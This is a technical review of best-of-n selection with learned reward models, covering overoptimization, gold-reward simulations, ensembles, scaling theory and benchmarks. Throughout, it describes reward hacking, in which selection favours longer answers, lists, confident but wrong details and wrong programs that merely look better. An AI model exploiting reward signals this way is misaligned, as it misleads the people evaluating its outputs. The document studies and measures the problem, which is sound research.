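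The benchmark's labels are partly responsible for such results. Four language models voted on most of the rankings, and people checked them. People ranked the stories themselves only where the models strongly disagreed. Language models' taste can be very different from writers'. In Chakrabarty's tests, GPT-4o preferred a paragraph by an award-winning author to an AI imitation only 7.5% of the time. A low score on Xia's benchmark may therefore reflect a difference in taste as well as a lack of judgment.

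Xia's best-of-n test used human rankings instead. Llama 3.1 wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators independently ranked all 16, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. Several reward models then each picked a story for each premise. When StoryReward, the team's own model, was compared with another, its pick had the lower human ranking in fewer than 30% of cases.

This comparison of reward models covers only n = 16. But because people ranked every candidate, the pool method from the first section could give the winner's expected human rank for every n from 1 to 16 without further annotation.

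In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit. The best reward models matched human preferences on 78% of new pairs, compared with 73% for the best general language model. In an online study, people's preferences also fit the reward models' rankings of newly generated stories. Like others measured on ordinary pairs, these agreement rates are weak evidence about selection from a large pool.

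Tests of humour have used especially wide gaps in quality. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), five experts on the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest judged pairs of captions from 50 contests. Some pairs contained the captions ranked 1st and 1,000th, and others contained those ranked 30th and 300th. The experts agreed strongly with each other, and the study's model did slightly worse than the best of them, former cartoon editor Bob Mankoff. Best-of-n at large n requires a much harder choice, closer to choosing between the captions ranked 1st and 2nd.

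### The ceiling on agreement

If raters disagree with one another, no reward model can agree with all of them. When every pair is equally disputed, the formula used earlier for the Reddit summaries gives the highest rate at which a model can agree with raters. This maximum is lower when some pairs are more disputed than others, but it is never below the rate at which raters agree with each other. The two rates are equal when raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others.

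In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs of images. When neither of two annotators called a tie, they chose the same image 83.8% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 84% and 91%. That is higher than for the Reddit summaries, where 72% agreement gives a ceiling between 72% and 83%. However, when ties are counted as a third answer, the image annotators' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49.

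In *Artificial Hivemind*, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's overall scores and people's ratings fell from 0.43 on all answers to 0.28 on the most disputed ones. Some of that fall would occur even with an ideal judge, because an average of conflicting ratings is less stable. Conversely, when Chakrabarty's team combined three writers' rankings, WQRM matched the majority more often than it matched individual writers.

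### Two groups with opposed tastes

A reward model can reach this ceiling and still serve half its users badly. Suppose, as in the first section's example of on-topic answers, that half of a base model's images match the prompt, and every rater prefers a matching image to a non-matching one. When two images both match or both fail to match, half of the raters always prefer the more vivid one and the other half always prefer the more muted one. The training data includes slightly more choices by people who like vivid images. The reward model therefore scores matching images highest and, within each group, gives a tiny bonus for vividness.

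On ordinary pairs, this reward model agrees with a randomly chosen rater 75% of the time. Two raters agree with each other equally often, and no single score could do better. The table gives win rates against an ordinary image from the base model.

| n | Raters who like vivid images | Raters who like muted images | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 64% | 72% |
| 16 | 94% | 56% | 75% |
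| 64 | 98% | 52% | 75% |

At first, both groups benefit because selection removes images that don't match the prompt. After n = 4, larger pools mostly make the images more vivid. The overall win rate levels off at 75%, as in the earlier example, even though one group is getting almost exactly what it wants and the other has lost nearly all of its earlier gain. Hiring more raters would only measure the 75% more precisely. The researchers would need to analyse each rater's choices separately to discover the split.

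Real tastes are probably less sharply divided. *TASTE* (2026) collected rankings of AI-generated graphic designs from five designers per prompt and found no sign of opposed factions. Part of its evidence is that the designers' combined preferences rarely formed cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. That doesn't rule out the split in this example, because when two groups have exactly opposite rankings, the majority preference is that of the larger group. The designers' rankings also showed some shared preference on every criterion, which is harder to reconcile with an even split. The study concludes that one reward model for everyone is a natural starting point.

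Even when raters don't divide into factions, their average rating is easier to predict than an individual's ratings. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 70,000 ratings of AI-generated images, with 15 people rating each image. HPSv3 put two images in the same order as the average rating 67.7% of the time, and in the same order as an individual's ratings 64.3% of the time. The team's personalized model, which used information about each person and a few of their earlier ratings, reached 66.3% for people who weren't in its training data.

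Two points is a small improvement, but selection can magnify small differences in score, as it can with flattery. Maerten's team also used the personalized model to rewrite prompts for particular users, and in a user study, people preferred images optimized for them to images optimized for someone else. The same reward model could also choose among candidates in best-of-n selection, though this study didn't use it that way. In the invented example, a separate reward model for each group would give both groups a win rate of 94% at n = 16.

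### Less variety among the winners

When one reward model picks every answer, the answers may also become more alike. Best-of-64 applies about as much selection pressure as accepting the top 4% of the base model's answers, and best-of-256 about as much as accepting the top 1%. Whether users would notice depends on how similar the top answers are. These may still vary widely in style if the reward model scores only how well they match the prompt, but they won't if it also scores one style higher. In the two-group example, the more muted half of the base model's range supplies 50% of the images at n = 1, 26% at n = 4 and 1% at n = 16.

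When Ma and colleagues selected the images that a classifier most confidently assigned to a given class, such as an animal or object, variety fell significantly. With enough search, the images collapsed towards a few types. Classifier confidence is a narrower standard than human preference, so a reward model might reduce variety less. But it would still score one image at a time, without accounting for whether previous users had received something similar.

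Raters who compare two answers to one prompt can't tell whether selection is reducing variety. Each rater may prefer the selected story even if every selected story has the same kind of ending, so the win rate can keep rising while variety falls. To measure the loss of variety, researchers have to compare selected stories with each other, across repeated draws for the same prompt and across different prompts.

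They also need to know how varied the candidates were before selection. *Artificial Hivemind* argues that language models already give very similar answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) questions how much of that similarity is surprising. The original study used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, but any two answers to the same prompt will have something in common. Schaeffer's team found that some similarity remained beyond that baseline, and that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

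More varied candidates can also make selection more useful. Across five search methods and three image models, Rawal's team found a correlation of 0.75 between the variety of the candidates and the automatic quality score of the final image. Variety may not have caused the higher scores, because the methods with more varied pools also tended to examine more candidates.

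## Simulated judges and the scaling laws drawn from them

Measuring how quality changes with n is expensive when people do the judging. For a one-percentage-point difference in win rate between two values of n to be twice its standard error, raters have to make about 20,000 comparisons at each n. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $300 per thousand comparisons in *AlpacaFarm*, so each point on the curve would cost $6,000. Testing ten reward models at ten values of n would cost $600,000.

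Several teams have therefore replaced the raters with a gold reward model, usually much larger than the reward models they want to test. The gold model labels the training comparisons, and smaller reward models learn from those labels and then select answers. The gold model scores the selected answers. Researchers define its score as the true quality, so they can judge millions of answers and see where quality peaks.

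### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A base model with 1.2 billion parameters answered a broad range of instructions. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the researchers marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

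Under best-of-n, the gold score first rose and then fell, following the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the selection pressure in nats and an ordinary answer from the base model scores zero on average. The coefficient $a$ sets how steeply the score rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the curve bends downwards.

If the quality of a base model's answers follows a normal distribution, the square root in $d$ makes a perfect selector's curve almost a straight line, with $b$ close to zero. The selector gains about 1.3 standard deviations per unit of $d$, whether n is 2 or 64.

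To find the peak, set the slope $a - 2bd$ to zero. This gives

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad \text{KL} = \frac{a^2}{4b^2}, \qquad R_{\max} = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

(One caption in the paper gives $a/(2b)$ as the maximum score, but that is the value of $d$ where the maximum occurs.)

Gao's team plotted the fitted coefficients without printing their values, so the table below uses invented ones, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$.

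| n | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is so flat near its peak that best-of-64 and best-of-60,000 give almost the same quality. Best-of-16 gives about four fifths of the maximum gain. The last part of the rise and the start of the fall would both be hard to detect in a human study.

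The peak's position is also very sensitive to the coefficients. If $b$ falls from 0.2 to 0.15, the peak moves from about 1,400 candidates to about 180,000, although the maximum gain rises only from 1.25 to 1.67. A small error in the fitted $b$ can therefore make the estimated best $n$ wrong by a factor of a hundred.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula predicted the gold score well.

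Both coefficients changed smoothly as reward models got larger, with $b$ falling roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. This let the researchers predict the peak gold score for different model sizes. They attribute the bend mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and think larger models score such answers more accurately.

The amount of training data had a less regular effect on $a$ and $b$. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same ones made no difference.

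A larger base model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection because its answers without selection were already better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same selection pressure as the smaller model's. This suggests that the position of the peak depends more on the reward model than on the base model, although the comparison covers only two base models.

### Label noise in AlpacaFarm

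Human raters are inconsistent, unlike Gao's gold reward model. Dubois and colleagues tried to imitate this inconsistency in AlpacaFarm, a simulator that uses language models as raters. They created 13 simulated raters by giving different prompts to GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model. These agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%).

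Good agreement with humans on ordinary pairs wasn't enough for simulated raters to reproduce the human results. When the team trained a reward model on the choices of a single GPT-4 rater, the win rate kept rising with n, and best-of-1024 looked much better than reinforcement learning, whereas with human raters reinforcement learning did better. The pool of 13 simulated raters also showed no overoptimization until the researchers flipped some of the labels at random.

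AlpacaFarm tested flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels. Clear overoptimization under best-of-n appeared only at 25% and above, and it generally got worse with more flips. AlpacaFarm adopted 25% because it was the lowest tested rate that produced the effect, so its resemblance to human data in this respect is partly a result of tuning.

The amount of noise was at least in a realistic range. A single crowdworker disagreed with the majority of three others 35% of the time, which is between the rates for the simulated pool (26%) and the pool with flipped labels (43%). The GPT-4 rater's rate was 10%.

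Random flips don't teach a reward model to prefer worse answers. If raters prefer an answer with probability $p$ and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, the new probability is

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

Randomly flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels doesn't change which answer has the majority, as long as $\varepsilon$ is below a half. But it shrinks the majority, so the reward model needs more data to find it. For closely matched answers, it needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons, which is 2.4 times as many at 17.5%, 4 times at 25% and 11 times at 35%. AlpacaFarm's 10,000 comparisons with a quarter of the labels flipped were therefore about as informative as 2,500 clean ones.

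This helps reconcile AlpacaFarm with Gao's results. Gao's team found a downturn without any noise, but with n as high as 60,000. Noise probably moves the peak to a smaller n, much as a smaller training set would.

AlpacaFarm also ran an experiment with human raters, 16 crowdworkers chosen from 34 candidates on Amazon Mechanical Turk because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. They supplied the comparisons for a reward model and then judged answers to 805 instructions against those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. The base model, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 7B, had a win rate of 44.3%. Best-of-1024 raised it to 50.7%, with a standard error of 1.8 points.

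The researchers report that human win rates rose and then fell as they optimized the reward more strongly. They base this on plots covering best-of-n, reinforcement learning and a method that retrains the base model on best-of-n winners. The printed numbers are less clear. Best-of-16 has a win rate of 51%, almost the same as best-of-1024, and the researchers put the best n at around 16. If the two win rates come from separate tests, they suggest a plateau. They may come from the same test, because the list of answer lengths for these human-trained models stops at best-of-128.

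Selection made the answers much longer. The base model's answers averaged 278 characters, compared with 479 for best-of-4, 565 for best-of-16 and 680 for best-of-128. Crowdworkers had preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and an answer with a list 69% of the time. The simulated raters' preferences were similar, at 64% and 63%. Dubois and colleagues still found invented facts in the longer answers of their retrained models, and couldn't tell whether accuracy had improved.

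### Ensembles and the errors they share

If noise makes each reward model wrong in its own way, averaging several of them should help. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ensembles of five reward models. The five had the same pretrained network and training comparisons, and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm supplied the gold scores, and n went up to 12,500.

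The team compared three ways to combine the five scores. One takes the average and another takes the lowest score. The remaining method subtracts a penalty from the average when the five scores disagree:

$$\text{score} = \text{average} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

With 25% of the labels flipped, the plain average still led to overoptimization, but the two more cautious methods did not. All three improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 75%. In head-to-head comparisons against a single reward model, the cautious methods did only slightly better than the plain average. With 44-million-parameter reward models at n = 12,500, they won 58.3% and 58.2% of comparisons, and the average won 57.8%.

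Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons instead of gold labels. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, each with different random starting values and text samples, then trained five reward models from each copy, for 25 in all. On ordinary pairs of Reddit summaries, the largest reward models were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

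Selection exposed much larger differences. The table covers summaries chosen by reward models with 3 billion parameters. The middle columns give the chosen summary's average score, first from the reward model that chose it and then from other reward models. The last column shows how often two reward models from different pretrained copies chose the same summary.

| n | Its own score | Score from the same pretrained copy | Score from a different copy | Same choice |
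|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 62% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 40% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 26% |

Two reward models choosing at random would pick the same summary out of 64 only 1.6% of the time, so 26% agreement is well above chance. Different choices can also be equally good, so the scores are more informative than the rate of agreement. At n = 64, the reward model that chose the summary scored it 2.21 points higher than an ordinary summary, while reward models from different pretrained copies scored it 1.68 points higher, or 76% of that gain.

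That share was also 76% at n = 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The absolute gap between the scores grew in proportion to the gain. Independent, normally distributed noise would produce the same pattern, and there is no sign that larger n had begun to lead to a worse kind of error. For the smaller reward models, the share fell slightly as n grew, from 83% to 80% for the smallest.

A curve fitted to the same figures can have a peak that isn't real. Gao's formula with $a = 1.16$ and $b = 0.123$ fits the gains measured by reward models from different copies to within 1%, and peaks at about 22 nats, or 12 billion candidates. Fitted to the selecting model's own scores, the formula also peaks, at tens of billions of candidates, but the winner's average score from that model cannot fall as n grows. A positive $b$ at small n may therefore reflect only a score distribution with fewer very high scores than a normal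 distribution. Gao and colleagues also found that the curves for their reward models' own scores bent slightly, though much less than those for the gold scores.

Averaging reward models from different copies improved the results. At n = 64, the selected summaries beat those of the base model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five from the same copy and 90.0% with five from different copies. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human comparisons. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, also favoured the ensembles.

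To see what averaging can't fix, write reward model $i$'s score for an answer as

$$r_i = q + s + e_i$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $s$ is an error that all the reward models share, and $e_i$ is an error of that model alone. If these individual errors are independent, averaging $k$ models leaves

$$\bar r = q + s + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

The variance of the individual part falls to $1/k$ of its original value, but $s$ stays the same. Penalizing disagreement doesn't remove $s$, because a shared error causes no disagreement. Taking the lowest of the five scores doesn't remove it either, since $s$ is part of every score.

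Eisenstein's 76% doesn't separate $q$ from $s$, because reward models may both score a summary highly either because it is good or because both learned to overrate its length. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such shared biases after reinforcement learning. In the chat data, about 8% of the preferred answers contained lists, as did about the same share of the rejected ones. After training against an ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers contained lists. Summaries doubled in length and contained longer copied passages. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries got shorter and included fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded each of these changes.

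Best-of-n applies less optimization pressure, but one of Coste and colleagues' examples suggests a similar limit. They asked for the closest airport to Seattle and used each of the three ensemble methods to select one of 12,500 answers. All three selected answers named Seattle–Tacoma International Airport, but they put it 17.6, 10.7 and 23.7 miles away, so at least two of the distances were wrong. The researchers judged the ensemble answers to be strong overall. A precise distance looks helpful, but the procedure does not check whether it is correct.

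### How far n can grow with the training data

Neither Gao's formula nor the ensemble experiments say how much selection a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad and colleagues derived an answer in a simplified model. They found that, up to constants, the best possible gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

for $M$ training comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats of selection pressure. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, more selection can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are best.

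In the model, every possible answer has an independent quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the answers suitable. The researchers choose pairs to compare without knowing the answers' quality or which prompt will come up later. The full upper limit on the expected gain $\Delta$ is

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

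The limit on $K$ comes from the cost of moving away from the base model. A standard inequality about KL divergence gives, for every positive number $t$,

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This bound holds even for a selector that knows every answer's true quality. Plotted against $d$, the bound is a straight line with a slope of 1.41 standard deviations, just above the 1.3 that a perfect best-of-n selector achieves at small n.

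A counting argument gives the limit on $M$. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and nothing is known about any other answer, so choosing one of those brings no expected gain. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared answers suit a new prompt. Even a selector that knew the exact quality of each of these could only pick the best one, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$.

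To show that the limit is nearly achievable, the researchers rank about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers by comparing every pair, which uses all $M$ comparisons. Choosing the highest-ranked suitable answer then gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(p\sqrt{2M})}$ when the budget $K$ is large enough. Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the limit and the achieved gain differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$ for large $M$. Random errors in the comparisons don't change the form of the result, but it requires more data to apply.

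For best-of-n, $K$ is about $\log n - 1$ when $n$ is large. Setting this equal to $\log(2pM)$ shows that the upper limit stops rising once $n$ reaches a fixed multiple of $pM$. In the full-ranking construction, the gain stops rising when $n$ reaches a multiple of $p\sqrt{M}$. The largest useful $n$ therefore grows at a rate between $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$. With 100 times as many comparisons, a developer could usefully increase $n$ by a factor of 10 to 100.

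The gain grows much more slowly. If $p = 1$ and constants don't matter, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by about 22%, and doubling the gain from its level at 10,000 would take $10^{16}$ comparisons.

This theory explains why quality levels off as n grows, but not why it would fall. Its reward model makes the best possible estimate of each answer's quality from the available comparisons, so the winner's expected quality always equals its predicted quality. A trained network can do worse by giving unfamiliar answers confident but wrong scores. A developer who uses this formula to choose n could therefore go past the point where quality starts to fall.

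Aouad's team tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold gain it reached at any n.

With the smallest model and no label noise, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But the simpler $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$, at 95.4% against 95.1%. For the larger reward models without noise, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better by a statistically significant margin. The results strongly support slow growth but are less decisive about the exact formula.

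Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts grew with $M$, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing more kinds of prompt. The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the n where it occurred, so they don't directly test how n may grow with $M$.

### Benchmarks that predict overoptimization

Finding the peak for one reward model takes hundreds of thousands of answers even without human raters, so developers usually rely on benchmarks of preferred and rejected answers. Loss on an ordinary test set may not predict how well a reward model holds up under selection. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss are equally robust, but in Coste's experiment the reward model with the highest loss of the five showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did.

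Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a better test of reward models. They ran best-of-n on 500 problems, with n up to 1,024, using 14 public reward models for mathematics. They fitted Gao's formula to both the reward model's score and the true score, and measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-score curve. The true score was either a strong reward model's score or whether the answer was correct.

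They then tried 16 ways to build a benchmark and checked how well each one predicted this measure. The table gives the share of variation explained ($r^2$) for two base models when correctness was the true score.

| Benchmark design | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| human solution against a wrong answer from an early GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| rewritten human solution against one wrong answer from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
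| rewritten human solution against nine such answers | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| three correct answers against three wrong ones, from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The design in the top row, used for mathematics in the popular benchmark RewardBench, predicted almost nothing. One reason is that the human solutions were much shorter than the machine-written ones, averaging 219 tokens against 407, so a reward model could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. In the other designs, either GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step or models also wrote the correct answers.

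In the last two designs, a reward model passes an item only if it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. This is closer to best-of-n, where a single overrated answer can win. Modest differences in accuracy on pairs become large on sets. If a reward model ranks each pair correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will rank one correct answer above nine wrong ones only 39% of the time. At 95% accuracy, it will do so 63% of the time.

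The benchmarks that best predicted overoptimization under best-of-n weren't the best at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues therefore advise using their measure as a diagnostic tool rather than a target. A high value may also mean either a plateau or a decline in true quality, because a reward model whose predictions are too optimistic has a large area between the curves even if true quality never falls.

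Mathematics was convenient because people agree on which answers are right. The team also tried code and safety, with nine reward models and n = 16. Their design predicted the results better than existing benchmarks did, but the evidence for safety was weak, and a language model judged the safety answers. The team did not ask human raters to judge selected answers where taste matters, so it is unclear whether such benchmarks would work for essays or advice.

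### Mistakes built into the gold score

A gold reward model learns from people, so it also learns the mistakes they share. When an experiment treats its scores as the truth, those mistakes count as correct. If raters overvalue confident detail, its scores probably do too, and a smaller reward model that copies this preference will look accurate. The experiment measures only how far the smaller model departs from the gold one, so it can't detect hidden overoptimization.

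Gao's paper contains an example of a gold score that was wrong. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the reward model selected "A sponge" at n = 10 and a pompous definition of a pothole at n = 30,000. The pothole answer had the higher gold score (0.55, against 0.48 for the sponge), but a person who knew the riddle would easily choose the sponge. The researchers note that individual questions don't follow the average trend, and one riddle is little evidence of how common such errors are.

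Mistakes shared between the judge and the reward model can also hide ordinary overoptimization. Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not transfer to people because reward models' scores are substantially correlated. Eisenstein's team saw evidence of this with reinforcement learning, where PaLM 2 detected more overoptimization than the large T5 reward model, which was trained on the same comparisons as the models it was judging. Human raters might notice a decline earlier than a gold reward model would, especially if the selected answers are visibly odd, like the overoptimized Reddit summaries.

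Other features of these experiments could move the peak in the other direction. Most of the reward models were very small, and some were trained on only a few thousand comparisons. With a modern reward model trained on much more data, the peak might come at a far larger n. Noise-free labels, on the other hand, make the reward model's task easier than it would be with real raters. The net effect of these differences is unpredictable, so a peak at n = 1,000 in a simulation is not an estimate of where human approval would peak.

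Flipping simulated labels at random doesn't reproduce the mistakes that human raters share. With more data, random errors largely cancel out, while a shared preference becomes easier to learn. AlpacaFarm came closer to real raters because its simulated raters also favored long answers and lists. But the same pool of simulated raters then judged the results, so their preference for length could raise the win rate whether or not the longer answers were better.

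Researchers could simulate raters who all share a bias toward length by labeling the training comparisons with a gold score plus a fixed bonus for length. They could then score the selected answers with and without the bonus. The score with the bonus would represent the raters' approval, and the score without it would represent the quality they were supposed to judge. If approval kept rising with n while quality fell, the experiment would show hidden overoptimization. Gao's, Coste's and Aouad's teams each used a single gold score for both approval and quality.

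## Tests with checkable answers, and why the highest scores decide

A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or whether a solution to a mathematics problem reaches the right final answer, whereas a gold reward model can be wrong about either. In these tasks, researchers know the true quality of every candidate without paying raters, so they can apply the pool method to thousands of answers and find where accuracy peaks as n grows.

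Tests with checkable answers are an imperfect comparison for subjective tasks, because many reward models learn from people's preferences, and people sometimes prefer a well-written wrong answer. If accuracy falls, the reward model could have misjudged what its raters like or correctly learned their mistakes, and a test of correctness doesn't show which.

### Quality at each score rank

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, ask whether best-of-n with a given reward model will eventually get worse as n grows, and if so, at what n. They use the scale from the first section, which gives each answer to a prompt a position $u$ between 0 and 1 according to its score. $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of the answers at position $u$, which for math problems is the share that are correct.

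Since the winner's position has density $n u^{n-1}$, as derived in the first section, the expected quality of the selected answer is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The value of best-of-n is therefore an average of $Q$, with weights that move towards the top ranks as n grows. The top fraction $d$ of ranks has a total weight of $1-(1-d)^n$. For the top 1%, that is 4% at n = 4, 47% at n = 64 and 92% at n = 256. At n = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1%, but only one in a hundred answers in an ordinary test set is from that group.

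The value of one more candidate has a similar formula. The new candidate changes the outcome only if it outscores the current winner. The chance that the current winner is below position $u$ and the new candidate is above it is $u^n(1-u)$, so

$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

where $dQ(u)$ is the change in quality at position $u$. The weights are never negative, so best-of-n can get worse only if $Q$ falls somewhere. The largest weight is at $u = n/(n+1)$, which means that the 65th candidate mostly tests whether quality is still rising around the 98th percentile. Gui and colleagues also prove that $V$ has no more turning points than $Q$. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, a developer can stop at the first n where another candidate doesn't help, because a larger n won't help either.

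### What a very high score means

Whether quality falls near the top depends on the reward model's errors. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and that the score is this value plus a random error. To reach a score of $s$, a correct answer needs an error of $s-1$ and a wrong answer needs an error of $s$. If $p$ is the density of the errors and $\mu$ is the share of answers that are correct, the odds that an answer with score $s$ is correct are

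$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} \cdot \frac{p(s-1)}{p(s)}$$

The table applies this formula to three kinds of error, assuming half of all answers are correct. Each figure is the chance that an answer with the given score is correct. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces very large errors much more often than a normal distribution does.

| Score | Gaussian (normal) errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
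|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

With Gaussian errors, the density falls by a larger factor with each extra point of error, so a higher score is always better evidence of a correct answer. With Laplace errors, the density falls by the same factor with each extra point, so a score above 1 is no better evidence than a score of 1. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 20 is almost as likely as an error of 19, so a score of 20 is little evidence of whether the answer is correct.

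As n grows, accuracy therefore keeps improving with Gaussian errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and eventually falls back to the base model's average with heavy-tailed errors. Gui and colleagues calculate that accuracy peaks at n = 11 in the heavy-tailed example. If even a small proportion of mostly Gaussian errors are heavy-tailed, accuracy still eventually falls back to that average, but at a larger n when the proportion is smaller.

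A better reward model also delays the decline. In simulations with very heavy tails, true quality peaked at n = 12 when its correlation with the scores was 0.5, and at n = 32 when the correlation was 0.95. Quality still fell after the peak at the higher correlation, but by less.

All this assumes that errors are equally large for good and bad answers. If bad answers have the most variable scores, they will take most of the top ranks as n grows, even with Gaussian errors, and best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random. In one of the researchers' simulations, true quality ranged from −1.73 to 1.73 with an average of 0. The quality of the selected answers fell by 1.94 between its peak and n = 512, so it must have ended below average. In another simulation with a clear decline, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

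Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reached much the same conclusion independently. They treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores. If the mean is $a$ points higher for correct answers, but the standard deviation is $b$ points larger for wrong ones, the best wrong answer catches up at roughly

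$$n^\star = e^{a^2/(2b^2)}$$

If the means are one point apart, $n^\star$ is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. The formula gives only the rough scale of the best n, but it suggests that a small difference in spread can determine whether a decline appears in any realistic test.

### Where accuracy fell in practice

To see how often real reward models fail in this way, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers to each of about 500 prompts per task. Four language models wrote the answers. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks: mathematics, science, general academic knowledge, Python programming and following precise instructions. For each of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with the average accuracy of all 32.

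The top four were less accurate than average in only six combinations, all on the programming problems (MBPP+). The table shows how often each of these reward models scored a correct program above a wrong one, and how much accuracy fell between the best n and n = 32.

| Reward model | Correct program ranked higher | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 |
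| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 |

Eurus-7B was the only reward model whose results clearly rose and then fell, peaking at n = 2. Four of the others ranked pairs of programs less accurately than a coin toss, so selecting with them was harmful from the start. A developer would have noticed this from an ordinary test on pairs. Across all 65 combinations, accuracy on pairs and accuracy on the top four answers were about equally good at predicting where a smaller n would help. In theory, a reward model can rank most pairs well and still misrank the highest-scoring answers, but none here clearly did. However, the test stopped at n = 32, where most winners come from the top 3% of answers by score.

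The wrong programs with the highest scores looked better than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, more likely to run without a syntax error and more likely to include a description of the function. A hurried rater might prefer them too, although this study didn't test that.

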